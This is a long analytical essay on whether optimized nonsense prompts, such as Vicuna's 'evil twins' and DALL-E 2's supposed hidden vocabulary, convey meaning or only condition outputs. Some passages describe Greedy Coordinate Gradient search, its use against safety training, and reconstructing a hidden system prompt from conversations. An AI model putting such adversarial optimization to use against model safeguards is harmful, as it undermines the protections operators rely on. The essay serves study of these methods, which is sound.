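# Nonsensical prompts that work: messages in a model's own language, or only conditions on its output?

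## Two readings of a nonsensical prompt that works

Some strings that look like gibberish make a language or image model produce specific, sensible output. Researchers mostly find these strings with search algorithms. Such a string may carry a message that the model decodes, perhaps in the model's own compressed language, or it may shift the model's predictions without carrying a message.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for a string that would make the model Vicuna respond much as it does to the plain request "Describe the star formation process." They found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They also showed GPT-4 a hundred responses to the plain request and asked it to guess the request. GPT-4 offered "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most readers would consider nearly the same question. Yet Vicuna's responses to the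 gibberish are much closer to its responses to the plain request than its responses to GPT-4's guess are. The question of what the gibberish is to the model matters for, among other things, simulator theory, the view that a language model imitates whatever process would have produced the text so far.

### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given a prompt $p$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; a program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $d$ is the product over its tokens:

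$$P(d\mid p)=\prod_i P(d_i\mid p,\,d_{<i})$$

So a prompt, whatever else it may be, fixes a probability distribution over responses. Melamed and colleagues compare a plain prompt $p^*$ with a candidate $p$ by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

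The divergence is the average log-probability that responses sampled from the plain prompt lose when the candidate replaces it. The gibberish about stars scores 4.4 and GPT-4's question 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical response becomes about 80 times less probable under the gibberish and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. Even small differences per token multiply into large factors over a response of many tokens. The measure is also sensitive to wording as well as topic. GPT-4's question presumably does badly because it invites answers that are phrased differently, so a low divergence is not the same as a shared meaning.

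Developers train a base model only to predict text, so it treats a prompt as the start of a document and might follow the request about stars with another exam question. They further train instruction-tuned models such as Vicuna to answer requests, so Vicuna responds by describing star formation.

The search that produced the gibberish, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens that look likely to raise the probability of the target output. It then tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats.

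### The conditioning reading and the message reading

The case for the conditioning reading starts with the fact that the search procedure does not reward readability. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) explains this using Bayes' rule. The search looks for the prompt $q$ that maximizes $P(a\mid q)$, the probability of the answer $a$. Finding the prompt that most probably led to $a$ would instead mean maximizing $P(a\mid q)\,P(q)$, where $P(q)$ is the prior probability of the prompt. Without the prior, the search does not favor English over gibberish, and there is vastly more gibberish. The Llama models' tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, hardly any of which a person would write. On 371 question-and-answer pairs, the search without a prior often found ten-token strings that had almost no fluency but made the answer far more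 probable than the real question did. With so many possible inputs, some will make the target answer probable, and no secret language is needed to explain why.

The missing prior can't be the whole explanation. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also ran a version of the search that penalized unlikely prompts, and from a random start it still ended in unreadable strings. Where the search starts and how it moves also matter. The argument also explains only why searches find gibberish, not what the model does with it.

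Every prompt conditions the model's output, including the plain request about stars, so saying that a nonsensical string shifts the model's probabilities doesn't distinguish it from any other prompt. The conditioning reading must also claim that the string has no further meaning to decode once someone has listed which outputs it makes more or less likely in the setting where the search found it.

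The most suggestive evidence for the message reading comes from an experiment with a single invented word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They adjusted only the vector that represents the new word, until using the word to describe the kind of answer they wanted produced single-sentence answers. Then they asked the model for synonyms. One that it gave was "lack", which doesn't mean "single-sentence" to an English speaker. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They also found that a prompt works quite well when it combines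 two trained words, one asking for a single sentence and the other for flattery.

That looks a good deal like a vocabulary, but it is a favourable case. Across seven concepts, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the target, while the first synonym the model offered closed only 25%. "Lack" is not wholly foreign, since Gemma suggested "absence" and "no" alongside it. A trained vector in an English sentence is also rather different from a string that a search has assembled from existing tokens.

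### Four claims inside the message reading

People who say that a model has its own language usually mean several things at once, some of which can be true while others are false. They mean that the string has content, that this content comes from the content of its parts, that the code belongs to the model and not to any human language, and that the string holds more content than plain language of the same length.

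A string can have content as a whole even if its parts have none. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, call a sign atomic if it shares no parts with the other signs in its system, as with many animal alarm calls. Composite signs share parts, but the order of the parts makes no difference, as in a code of a's and b's where the receiver attends only to the ratio between them. In combinatorial signs, such as human sentences, the order also matters. A nonsensical prompt that works might be atomic, composite or combinatorial, and evidence that it has content does not show which.

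The claim that these prompts are compressed also needs its own evidence. The gibberish about stars is 39 characters long, slightly longer than the 36-character request it matches. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length might yield shorter equivalents in future work.

Both readings tend to overlook a rival to the idea that the code is the model's own, which is that these strings work because of leftover human language. "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" contains "of stars", a misspelling of "effect" and what could be the start of "produce". Some of the searches by Melamed and colleagues begin from GPT-4's readable guess, so a few English fragments may have survived. Others do seem to arise during the search. In Cherepanova and Zou's *Talking Nonsense* (2024), gibberish optimized to make models output passages from Wikipedia often contained "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki",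 although those words never occur in the target passages. Its tokens were more predictable from their neighbours than random tokens are, but less predictable than those in natural text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni's *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that the model OPT-1.3b is better at naming the continent a place belongs to when the place name is followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than when it is followed by "belongs to the continent of". The nonsensical string contains the name of a continent and an equals sign, which makes this result less surprising.

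If a nonsensical prompt works because it contains remnants of human language, then it has content, and that content may well come from its parts, but the prompt is in misspelled human language, not the model's own.

### What makes a signal a message

Paul Grice tied meaning to the intentions of a speaker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognizes her intention. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head is reason enough by itself to believe it, so the last condition fails, and on Grice's account Herod has not meant that John is dead. Grice and Stephen Schiffer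 revised the conditions several times, but every version still requires a speaker with intentions. Grice also denied that a tendency to produce a belief is enough for meaning. According to Sacramento State's *Philosophy of Language* course notes, he objected to Stevenson's proposal that it is, because any thought that a sentence tends to produce in an audience would then count as part of what the sentence means.

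By this standard, the gibberish about stars means nothing, because the search algorithm has no intentions and the researchers who run it do not intend the model to recognize their intentions. This result is not very informative, however, because it would be the same even if the string turned out to be a well-formed sentence in a language that only the model could read.

David Lewis's account requires less of the sender. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston sees how the British are coming and hangs one lantern for land or two for sea. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares the defences accordingly. The sexton follows a rule for which sign to show in each situation, and Revere follows a rule for how to act on each sign. The lanterns work as signals because the two rules fit each other. Lewis assumed rational agents, but Brian Skyrms later showed, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith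 recount, that natural selection or trial-and-error learning can produce the same fit in creatures with little or no psychology.

That more or less allows the optimizer to count as a sender, since it works by trial and error. But it is an odd sender, because in a Lewis system each side's behaviour is shaped by the other's. Here the model's parameters stay frozen, only the optimizer adapts, and the model gains nothing by responding as it does. The search also makes random choices, so it may send different strings for the same target. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat communication as a matter of degree and would presumably class this as a marginal case. They also warn that people are "enthusiastic sign-detectors", quick to see a sender and a receiver where only part of the structure exists.

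*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes informational from functional content, a distinction that matches the two readings fairly well. A signal has informational content if it changes the probabilities of states of the world, and that content is the list of those probabilities given the signal. With four equally likely states and a signal that leaves only the second of them open, the content is ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. Functional content also requires a selection process that keeps sender and receiver at an equilibrium, and the content is whichever state of the world helps to keep them there. If a receiver responded to every signal with the worst available act, the signals would keep all their informational content but have no functional content.

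Skyrms allows signals to carry information about the receiver's acts as well as about the world, and in that sense an optimized prompt has informational content almost by definition. The message reading requires something closer to functional content, which is hard to claim because these strings have a one-sided history. Its defenders can instead make the weaker claim that the model handles the string the way it handles English sentences, whose history is two-sided. Because this claim is about what the model does, experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

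### Five tests

| Test | If the string carries a message | If it only conditions the output |
|---|---|---|
| New contexts: embed the string in other text | The same content turns up there | The effect fades or changes outside the original setting |
| Parts: change one part of the string | The matching part of the output changes | The output changes in no orderly way |
| New tasks: have the model define, translate or negate the string | The model can do it | The model fails, because the search rewarded only one output |
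| Other models: give the string to a different model | It works if the models share the code | It works if the models have learned similar statistics |
| Internal state: compare the model's activations with those for the plain counterpart | The two come together well before the output | They agree only near the output |

Leftover human language would pass most of these tests to some degree. For example, the words "of stars" still refer to stars in a new context, for a new task and in a different model. Passing is therefore evidence that the model has its own code only if the string has no fragments that a person could recognize, or if the experimenter has shown that those fragments don't cause the string's effect.

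When a nonsensical prompt fails in a new context, this is weak evidence against reading it as a message, because the effect of ordinary words also depends on context. Success in a new context is stronger evidence for that reading, especially if the new context is very different from the one used to find the prompt.

In the parts test, a prompt's sensitivity to each token doesn't show that each token stands for part of a message. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder and found that this generally disturbed the output more for optimized prompts than for plain ones. But a combination lock also depends on every digit, though no digit stands for a part of what is in the safe. To support the message reading, swapping one token would have to change one part of the request, such as stars to soil, and leave the rest alone. If no swap did this, that would be evidence only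 against content built from parts, because a sign without meaningful parts would fail the test too. Similarly, a string that still works after its tokens are shuffled may still be a sign made of meaningful parts.

New tasks seem the most informative of the five. Hewitt and colleagues trained their invented words only to produce certain kinds of answer, yet the model could often describe in English what a word did. Replacing the word with this description closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the word itself. The exception was a word trained to make the model say "like" more often, which closed the whole gap (103%) while the model's description closed only 32%. If the conditioning reading were right, we would expect roughly this pattern for every word. The results remain ambiguous because a trained vector may have ended up close to an ordinary English word, in which case the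 model is describing that word.

Transfer to other models is the hardest result to interpret. A code private to one model should not work on others, so a prompt that transfers is evidence against the strongest form of the message reading, though the models could still share a code. The conditioning reading can also explain transfer, since models trained on much the same text will learn much the same associations.

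Studying models' internal states has not yet settled which reading is right. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token of each prompt. The classifiers distinguished optimized prompts from plain ones with high accuracy, even though the outputs were similar. Surprisingly, the same method could barely distinguish plain prompts from randomly generated ones, which suggests that the classifiers were not just detecting strange tokens. But optimized and plain prompts could still have the same content, since a classifier could probably also distinguish a French sentence from its English translation.

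They also turned each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for the two prompts. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ more from the start but converged similarly late. The divergence in the middle layers somewhat favours the conditioning reading, because any content the two prompts shared should show up before the final layers. The late convergence favours neither reading, because the researchers had optimized the prompts for similar output and discarded those whose output differed too much. The provisional predictions are also only indirect evidence of what a middle layer represents.

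## The hidden vocabulary claimed for DALL-E 2

In the best-known case of a nonsensical prompt that works, the strings came from the model itself, not from a search algorithm. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, generated pictures from written descriptions. When asked for a picture with words in it, the model often produced shapes that looked like text but spelled nothing. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, claimed that this lettering is less random than it looks and reveals a vocabulary that the model developed internally.

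### Lettering as a prompt

Daras and Dimakis could send prompts to DALL-E 2 but could not inspect its workings. They asked for a picture that was likely to contain text, copied out the letters by eye and submitted them as a new prompt. "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" gave them a picture containing "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". The first string produced pictures of vegetables and the second produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. Running the farmers prompt again gave "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". About half of the images from that string showed bugs or pests, and the rest showed mostly other animals. A picture of two whales talking about food contained "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced pictures of seafood.

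They then used the strings inside English phrases. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds eating bugs in only some of the images. When they asked for the bird string in different styles, such as a painting or a cartoon, the images still showed something that flies, though sometimes it was an insect.

Daras and Dimakis report that much of the lettering gave random images when used as a prompt, and that finding reliable strings took a lot of experimentation, including choices about which part of the lettering to use. They don't report how many strings they tried, so nobody can work out a success rate. The spelling is also uncertain. On their project page, the string that produces birds is "Apoploe vesrreaitars" in one place, and the whales' line is "Wa ch zod rea".

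### Why every string produces a picture

DALL-E 2 doesn't draw from the letters of a prompt directly. A text encoder called CLIP first turns the prompt into a vector, and the generator produces a picture to fit that vector. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions. One network turns a caption $s$ into a vector $T(s)$, another turns a picture $x$ into a vector $I(x)$, and training adjusts both so that a caption and its own picture point in similar directions. With all vectors scaled to length one, the loss for caption $i$ in a batch is

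$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(T(s_i)\cdot I(x_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(T(s_i)\cdot I(x_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that controls how heavily near misses count. The loss is small when the caption's vector lies closer to its own picture than to the other pictures in the batch. A similar loss runs from pictures to captions. After enough training, "bird" and "a robin on a branch" both lie near pictures of birds.

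Nothing restricts $T$ to sensible text. CLIP's tokenizer can split any string into pieces that have vectors, so every string gets a position, and every position has a nearest concept. Captions written by people contain hardly any strings like "Contarra ccetnxniams", so training does little to determine where such strings land. The generator also always produces an image. OpenAI trained it to produce coherent images for any input text, so, according to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, it is no surprise that gibberish gives good pictures. *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, tested this with "wltlttf", a garbled name from an early neural network that invented paint colours, and DALL-E 2 produced a crisp, identifiable set of images. A clear picture is therefore no evidence that the string belongs to a vocabulary.

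Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that exploit a quirk in a network. On this account, $T(\text{Apoploe vesrreaitais})$ happens to be close to $T(\text{bird})$. They had no access to the encoder inside DALL-E 2 and did not measure the distance. The conjecture is much more modest than the paper's title, because every string has a position and this one's would just happen to be near that of "bird".

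It also leaves open what happens in a longer prompt. CLIP encodes the whole prompt together, so the position of a string on its own doesn't determine the position of a phrase that contains it. The word "bird" still adds birds when it appears in a longer phrase because people have used it in many captions alongside many different words, but nobody had used "Apoploe vesrreaitais" that way.

### How much could be luck

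Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the strings in other phrases. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, he got sea-related things when he added "3D render" to the bug string, and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reports that when he repeated the whale prompt, the first few pictures had no legible lettering. A later one read "Evve waeles", which Hilton took to be nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He thought Daras had been lucky that his whales' line produced food.

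Hilton conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds every time and that there is "for sure something to this". Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes his best guess, which was that this happens by random chance or, just possibly, because the string looks like the two-part Latin name of a species.

Daras answered that the vocabulary works in easy prompts, and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. He suggested that the strings might leave the generator with low confidence, so that a small change pushes it in a random direction. He added that an adversarial attack need not work every time, since unpredictable behaviour in one case out of ten would still be a security problem. This is a fair defence of the security claim, but it gives up much of the claim about vocabulary. Ordinary words depend on context too, but a word like "beetle"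 keeps its meaning in a prompt for a 3D render, which is about as undemanding a context as an image model gets.

Fraser (2026), *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provides figures for a rough estimate of how likely someone would be to find a string like the bird one by chance. Fraser gave 354 words and strings to Stable Diffusion 1.5, another image model with a CLIP encoder, and generated 16 images from each. A string's score is the share of its images whose closest match, among all 5,664 images, came from the same string. Of 150 random strings, three scored 16 out of 16. If DALL-E 2 behaved similarly, someone who tried 50 random strings would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that gave perfectly consistent pictures.

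Two of those three were already in use. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna, and "coxen" occurs in the name of an endangered Australian parrot. Fraser attributed the third, "wtxmtb", to a coincidence in how the tokenizer splits it. It scored higher for consistency than "goblin" and "fungus", so consistency is a poor measure of meaning.

These figures come from a different model and don't show how often a random string gives birds in particular. But Daras and Dimakis had asked for farmers and vegetables, not birds, and would presumably have been just as struck by a string that always gave horses.

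DALL-E 2 may also have produced the vegetables and the seafood simply because it draws food rather often. The AI Weirdness blogger asked it for a set of Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes and fed three of the garbled labels back in. "Crammmuts" and "Hamarkys" gave food, often in bowls, and so did some of the images from "lramioicss". But "cnlomeno", a label from a picture of common mammals, also gave food in bowls, along with some grand architecture. If strings that the encoder can't place tend to produce food, then vegetables from "Vicootes" are little evidence that the string means vegetables. Testing this would require feeding in a few hundred random strings and counting how many produce food. Daras and Dimakis report no such comparison, and the trials on the blog were, by the blogger's own account, unsystematic.

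### Swifts and weavers

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offers a more specific explanation of the birds. CLIP's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur side by side, so common words end up whole while rare strings are split into fragments. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its opening fragments with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families. Those fragments would have appeared in captions of bird pictures, so the encoder may have associated the made-up phrase with birds too.

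Millière offers this only as a possible, and perhaps partial, cause. He also thinks the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may mislead, because even this string may be less firmly tied to birds than the word "bird" is. He found that made-up words can reliably produce particular kinds of image when they contain pieces of existing words or resemble those words in form.

Fraser's figures support the same conclusion. Besides the random strings, Fraser also built and tested 200 nonsense words from clusters such as "cr-", "sn-" and "-oid", which occur in English words with related meanings. These words scored 0.371 on average, against 0.209 for pronounceable random strings and 0.141 for strings of consonants. Fraser attributes the higher scores to the clusters' sound symbolism and highlights three words that had perfect scores and no source in existing language. "Snudgeoid" gave robots, "crashax" gave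 off-road vehicles, and "broomix" gave characters in the style of Asterix.

The selection isn't consistent, though. Fraser disqualified "crashor" because it contains "crash" and "groomus" because it contains "groom", but kept "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". The remaining word, "snudgeoid", shares its ending with "android" and "humanoid". Fragments of human words explain the results at least as well as sound symbolism does, and the results don't support the idea that the model has a code of its own.

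If the subword explanation is right, the bird string has content in much the way that a misspelled word does. But nobody has offered a comparable explanation for "Vicootes" or for the bug string, and nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of replacing "Apo" and "plo" while keeping the rest. The different spellings are weak evidence for Millière's explanation, because if "vesrreaitars" was not just a slip on the project page, the end of the string can vary and the prompt still produces birds.

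Aaron Snoswell weighed several explanations in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* and found none complete. He noted that removing single characters from the gibberish words seems to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways, which wouldn't obviously happen by pure chance. This might mean that parts of the string stand for parts of the picture. But removing one letter can also make the tokenizer split the string differently, so the encoder receives several new tokens at once. An experimenter would have to swap whole tokens to tell these two explanations apart.

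### Styles and combinations

Later work on Midjourney, a rival image generator, makes the style trials less persuasive, though at first sight they are the best evidence that the bird string keeps its content in new contexts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognize, such as invented names, altered words, and words from Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting images they identified ten, which they call default images, that kept recurring in response to unrelated prompts. One, nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where her hat should be.

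The prompt "kinkku", Finnish for ham, also triggers default images. When Simonen and colleagues asked for it in a cubist style or in oil on canvas, the same motifs appeared in the new style. A motif can evidently survive a change of style even if the model recognized nothing in the prompt, so the flying things in the DALL-E 2 pictures needn't reflect any meaning in the string.

Default images don't fully explain the birds. Simonen and colleagues distinguish their finding from a secret language because many unrelated prompts lead to the same picture. If birds had been such a default for DALL-E 2, other gibberish should have produced them often, but the trials on the AI Weirdness blog mostly produced food, with the occasional stork. The ten Midjourney images also depended partly on a fixed seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. With other seeds, the same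 prompt gave different images that shared only some motifs. Still, the phenomenon also appears with ordinary users' prompts, where clusters of similar images from dissimilar prompts made up just under 5% of 757,728 images generated from short prompts.

The picture of birds eating bugs is weak evidence for a language whose words combine, because the word "eating" was English and birds eating bugs is what anyone would expect from those two animals and that verb. A better test would have swapped the strings and asked for bugs eating birds, but the paper doesn't mention one. The result shows at most that each string contributed its own concept, which could also happen in a code without word order.

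Gibberish words don't necessarily produce coherent compound images, which Snoswell took as a sign against a language. This is weak evidence too, because DALL-E 2 also had trouble combining plain English words. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, whereas "a fish and an ingot" never did.

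When Rassin and colleagues entered the prompt "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew construction cranes as well as birds, although the prompt didn't contain the word "crane". They infer that the model maps a prompt into a space of concepts before it draws. If so, the generator responds to a region of that space, regardless of which string led there, which might explain how the nonsense strings work. Daras and Dimakis conjectured roughly the same about CLIP.

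The other tests from the opening section can hardly be applied here. DALL-E 2 could produce images from a string but could not define, translate or negate it. Daras and Dimakis report no trials on other models and only ask whether Google's Imagen, which uses a language model in place of CLIP, has a similar vocabulary. It also remains a conjecture that the bird string is close to "bird" in the model's internal states.

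### Whether DALL-E 2 was a sender

DALL-E 2 is closer to a real sender than an optimizer that assembles a string and uses it only as a prompt. The same model drew the lettering in response to one prompt and then responded to that lettering in another. This would be signalling in Lewis's sense only if the model's rule for turning topics into letters fit its rule for turning letters back into topics.

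These two rules had no chance to adapt to each other during training, because OpenAI used existing pictures and captions and did not feed the model's own lettering back in as prompts. Any fit between them would have to come from the human writing that both were learned from. Some fit is likely, since pictures on the internet often contain words from their captions. AI Weirdness describes how a request for a Halifax pier can produce a picture covered in more or less legible versions of "Halifax", and how a picture of common mammals included the labels "Commmals" and "Almals". A scrambled copy of a word may still lead the encoder to the right region, much as a misspelled search query often finds the right page. "Evve waeles" looks like an example of such scrambling, though "Apoploe vesrreaitais" does not.

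Joscha Bach (2022) argued that the birds are real but their connection with the lettering is spurious. He said DALL-E 2 pieces together letters and features of letters without enough resolution to spell consistently, so it produces different "secret words" every time. This would be a serious problem for the message reading, since signs that change at random don't follow a code. Daras and Dimakis could have tested it by repeatedly asking for birds with subtitles and looking for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in the results, but their paper describes no such test.

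The evidence that the lettering fits its topic consists of a few hand-picked cases, interpreted generously. The prompt "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, which the farmers' caption mentioned. The caption didn't mention birds or bugs, which count as a match only because farmers might plausibly talk about them. Farmers might also talk about the weather, tractors or dogs, so it is hard to think of a picture that would have counted as a miss.

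### Later image models

Outside researchers can probably no longer rerun the original trials. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave May 12, 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reports that the company removed developers' access earlier in the year. No one appears to have repeated the procedure on an image model from 2025 or 2026 and published the results.

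The closest thing to a replication is a short post by the database company Weaviate, written when DALL-E 3 was new. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* reports that the method still worked and that the string "cagama gur gerano" meant "a fantasy creature". It gives no counts and no comparison with random strings. The initial prompt was again about two farmers and their vegetables, so if the string did mean a fantasy creature, the text in the image had little to do with the prompt that produced it.

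Repeating the experiment on a newer model could also provide more evidence about language models than the original does. CLIP's text encoder matches captions with pictures and does not predict text, so the DALL-E 2 case is only indirect evidence about models that do. Some later image models have replaced or supplemented CLIP. Among the models in *Follow the Flow* (2025), SDXL-Turbo still uses CLIP, but FLUX relies mainly on T5-XXL, a large text model from Google, and SANA uses Google's language model Gemma. With SANA, a garbled string would pass through a network trained to predict text, although the image generator would use that network's internal states, not its predictions.

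## Plain prompts and their optimized equivalents

With language models, researchers can measure how closely a nonsensical string matches the plain words it seems to stand for, which Daras and Dimakis could only judge by eye. Melamed, Kim and colleagues did this for a hundred ordinary requests in *PROPANE* (2023). The final version of that paper, which Melamed and colleagues published at the conference EMNLP in 2024, contains the gibberish about stars and calls these strings evil twins. An evil twin is an optimized prompt, usually unreadable, that makes a model respond much as it would to a given plain prompt.

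### From responses to a prompt

The researchers give a plain prompt $p^*$ to a model and sample 100 responses, $d_1$ to $d_{100}$. They then search for the prompt under which those responses are most probable:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)$$

This is a maximum-likelihood problem, and solving it also minimizes the estimated KL divergence from the plain prompt. The divergence is an average over responses to $p^*$, so the samples provide an estimate of it:

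$$\hat d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)$$

The first sum doesn't contain $p$, so it is the same for every candidate. The candidate with the lowest estimated divergence is therefore the one with the highest second sum, which is the one maximum likelihood picks. For any fixed candidate, the estimate approaches the true divergence as the number of responses grows.

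The searcher therefore needs only the responses and a model that reports its probabilities, not $p^*$ itself. Melamed and colleagues suggest that someone could use this method to reconstruct a hidden system prompt from a set of conversations.

The search uses the Greedy Coordinate Gradient procedure, which changes one token at a time and keeps the number of tokens fixed. It starts either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from a prompt that GPT-4 suggested after reading the 100 responses (a warm start). Other researchers have used similar optimizers to attack models' safety training. The main tests used Vicuna-7b and 100 requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training models.

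### What the divergence measures

GPT-4 suggested five prompts for each set of responses, and the researchers picked one at random for each search. Searches for the request about stars used different suggestions, so the results include several English paraphrases and several strings of gibberish.

| Prompt compared with "Describe the star formation process." | Origin | Divergence | How much less probable a typical response becomes |
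|---|---|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4 | 0.7 | 2 times |
| D CreensiveSeqarfuce describing star* formed monde | warm start with a penalty on unlikely prompts | 3.5 | 33 times |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | warm start | 4.4 | 80 times |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | cold start | 5.3 | 200 times |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4 | 13.2 | 540,000 times |
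| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4 | 16.3 | 12 million times |

The last column again assumes natural logarithms, which fits the paper's use of $e$ in its formula for token probabilities. For a 100-token response, a divergence of 4.4 means each token is about 4% less probable on average, and a divergence of 16.3 means each is about 15% less probable.

All three gibberish strings have a lower divergence from the original prompt than two accurate English paraphrases, but a higher one than a third. That third paraphrase repeats the words "star formation process", and Vicuna's replies presumably echo the phrase, so a low divergence seems to reflect shared wording at least as much as shared meaning. Another request in the set shows this more clearly. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5" has the same meaning and answer as "Calculate 7 times 5", yet the divergence between them is 4.7, slightly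 higher than that between the star gibberish and its original.

GPT-4's suggestions also sometimes lose because they change the request. For "Suggest an interesting book to read", GPT-4 offered "Can you suggest an inspiring book for starting up a business?", which scored 27.4, while the gibberish twin scored 2.5. Vicuna recommended *The Alchemist* in response to both the original and the twin, but answered GPT-4's question with books for entrepreneurs. The twin's better score in such cases is weak evidence that gibberish can outdo a faithful paraphrase.

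### Warm and cold starts

With a warm start, the search beat GPT-4's suggestion on 92% of the 100 requests. With a cold start it did so on only 54%, which Melamed and colleagues describe as roughly on par. The cold-start result is better evidence about gibberish, though it is less striking.

A warm-started search has a built-in advantage because it starts with GPT-4's suggestion and edits it to improve the same score used to compare the prompts. It can also return a readable prompt. One search started from "What is the star formation process?" and returned it unchanged. Another turned "Tell me what to bring on a two-day hiking trip" into "Ste me what to bring mu po two-day hiking trip mult", which improved the divergence from 4.8 to 3.4. That string is still readable, so only the improvement from the edits needs explaining.

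GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers asked it for brief suggestions and then picked one of the five at random. Scores in the star example ranged from 0.7 to 16.3, so the best of the five would probably have often done much better. For the request to explain the basic components of a relational database, one GPT-4 suggestion scored 1.7, while the warm-started twin, which began from a different suggestion, scored 4.6.

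Cold starts avoid the worry that English words survive optimization, and they still do about as well as a randomly chosen GPT-4 suggestion. A string that nobody would call a sentence often matches the original prompt's effect as closely as a fluent sentence does. But these strings still contain recognizable words related to the original prompts, some of them in other languages. The cold-started version of "Calculate 7 times 5" contains "Seven", "times" and "fünf", German for five. The version of "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains "Cuando", Spanish for when, along with "nuclear" and most of the Russian verb for "use". The version of the database request includes "Datenbank", German for database.

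These searches began with arbitrary tokens, so the relevant words can't be remnants of a readable starting point. The search must have found them because they raised the probability of the responses. This supports the leftover-language explanation over a private code, though the leftovers come from several human languages. The search understandably mixes them, because if Vicuna has learned that "fünf" and "five" are related, the gradient will favour both, and the objective doesn't require a consistent language.

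The cold-started strings with the lowest divergences tend to contain words that name their topics. The twin of "Explain what an API is", with a divergence of 0.8, contains "define", "How" and "Api". The string for a request to explain the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God" did much worse, with a divergence of 36.8. It contains "phrase" but nothing recognizable about waves or God. The search may have had too few tokens to convey so specific a request, or it may have got stuck.

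Foreign fragments aren't necessary either. When Melamed and colleagues removed the roughly 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens that don't occur in a sample of English text, the warm-started search still beat GPT-4's suggestions on 94% of requests. The resulting strings had fewer odd characters but were hardly more readable. For the relational database, the search produced "inding vitalouch basic components concerningyp relational databaseak".

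The researchers report similar results on three other models, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2B, using 100 requests about writing code and a warm start from GPT-4. Because these runs all used warm starts, they add only to the less informative half of the evidence.

### Transfer between models

Melamed and colleagues also gave twins to three commercial models and asked GPT-4 to rate the responses. Of 100 twins, 75 earned the top rating on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. They call this transfer remarkable, and it would be if the twins were written in a code that had developed only in Vicuna.

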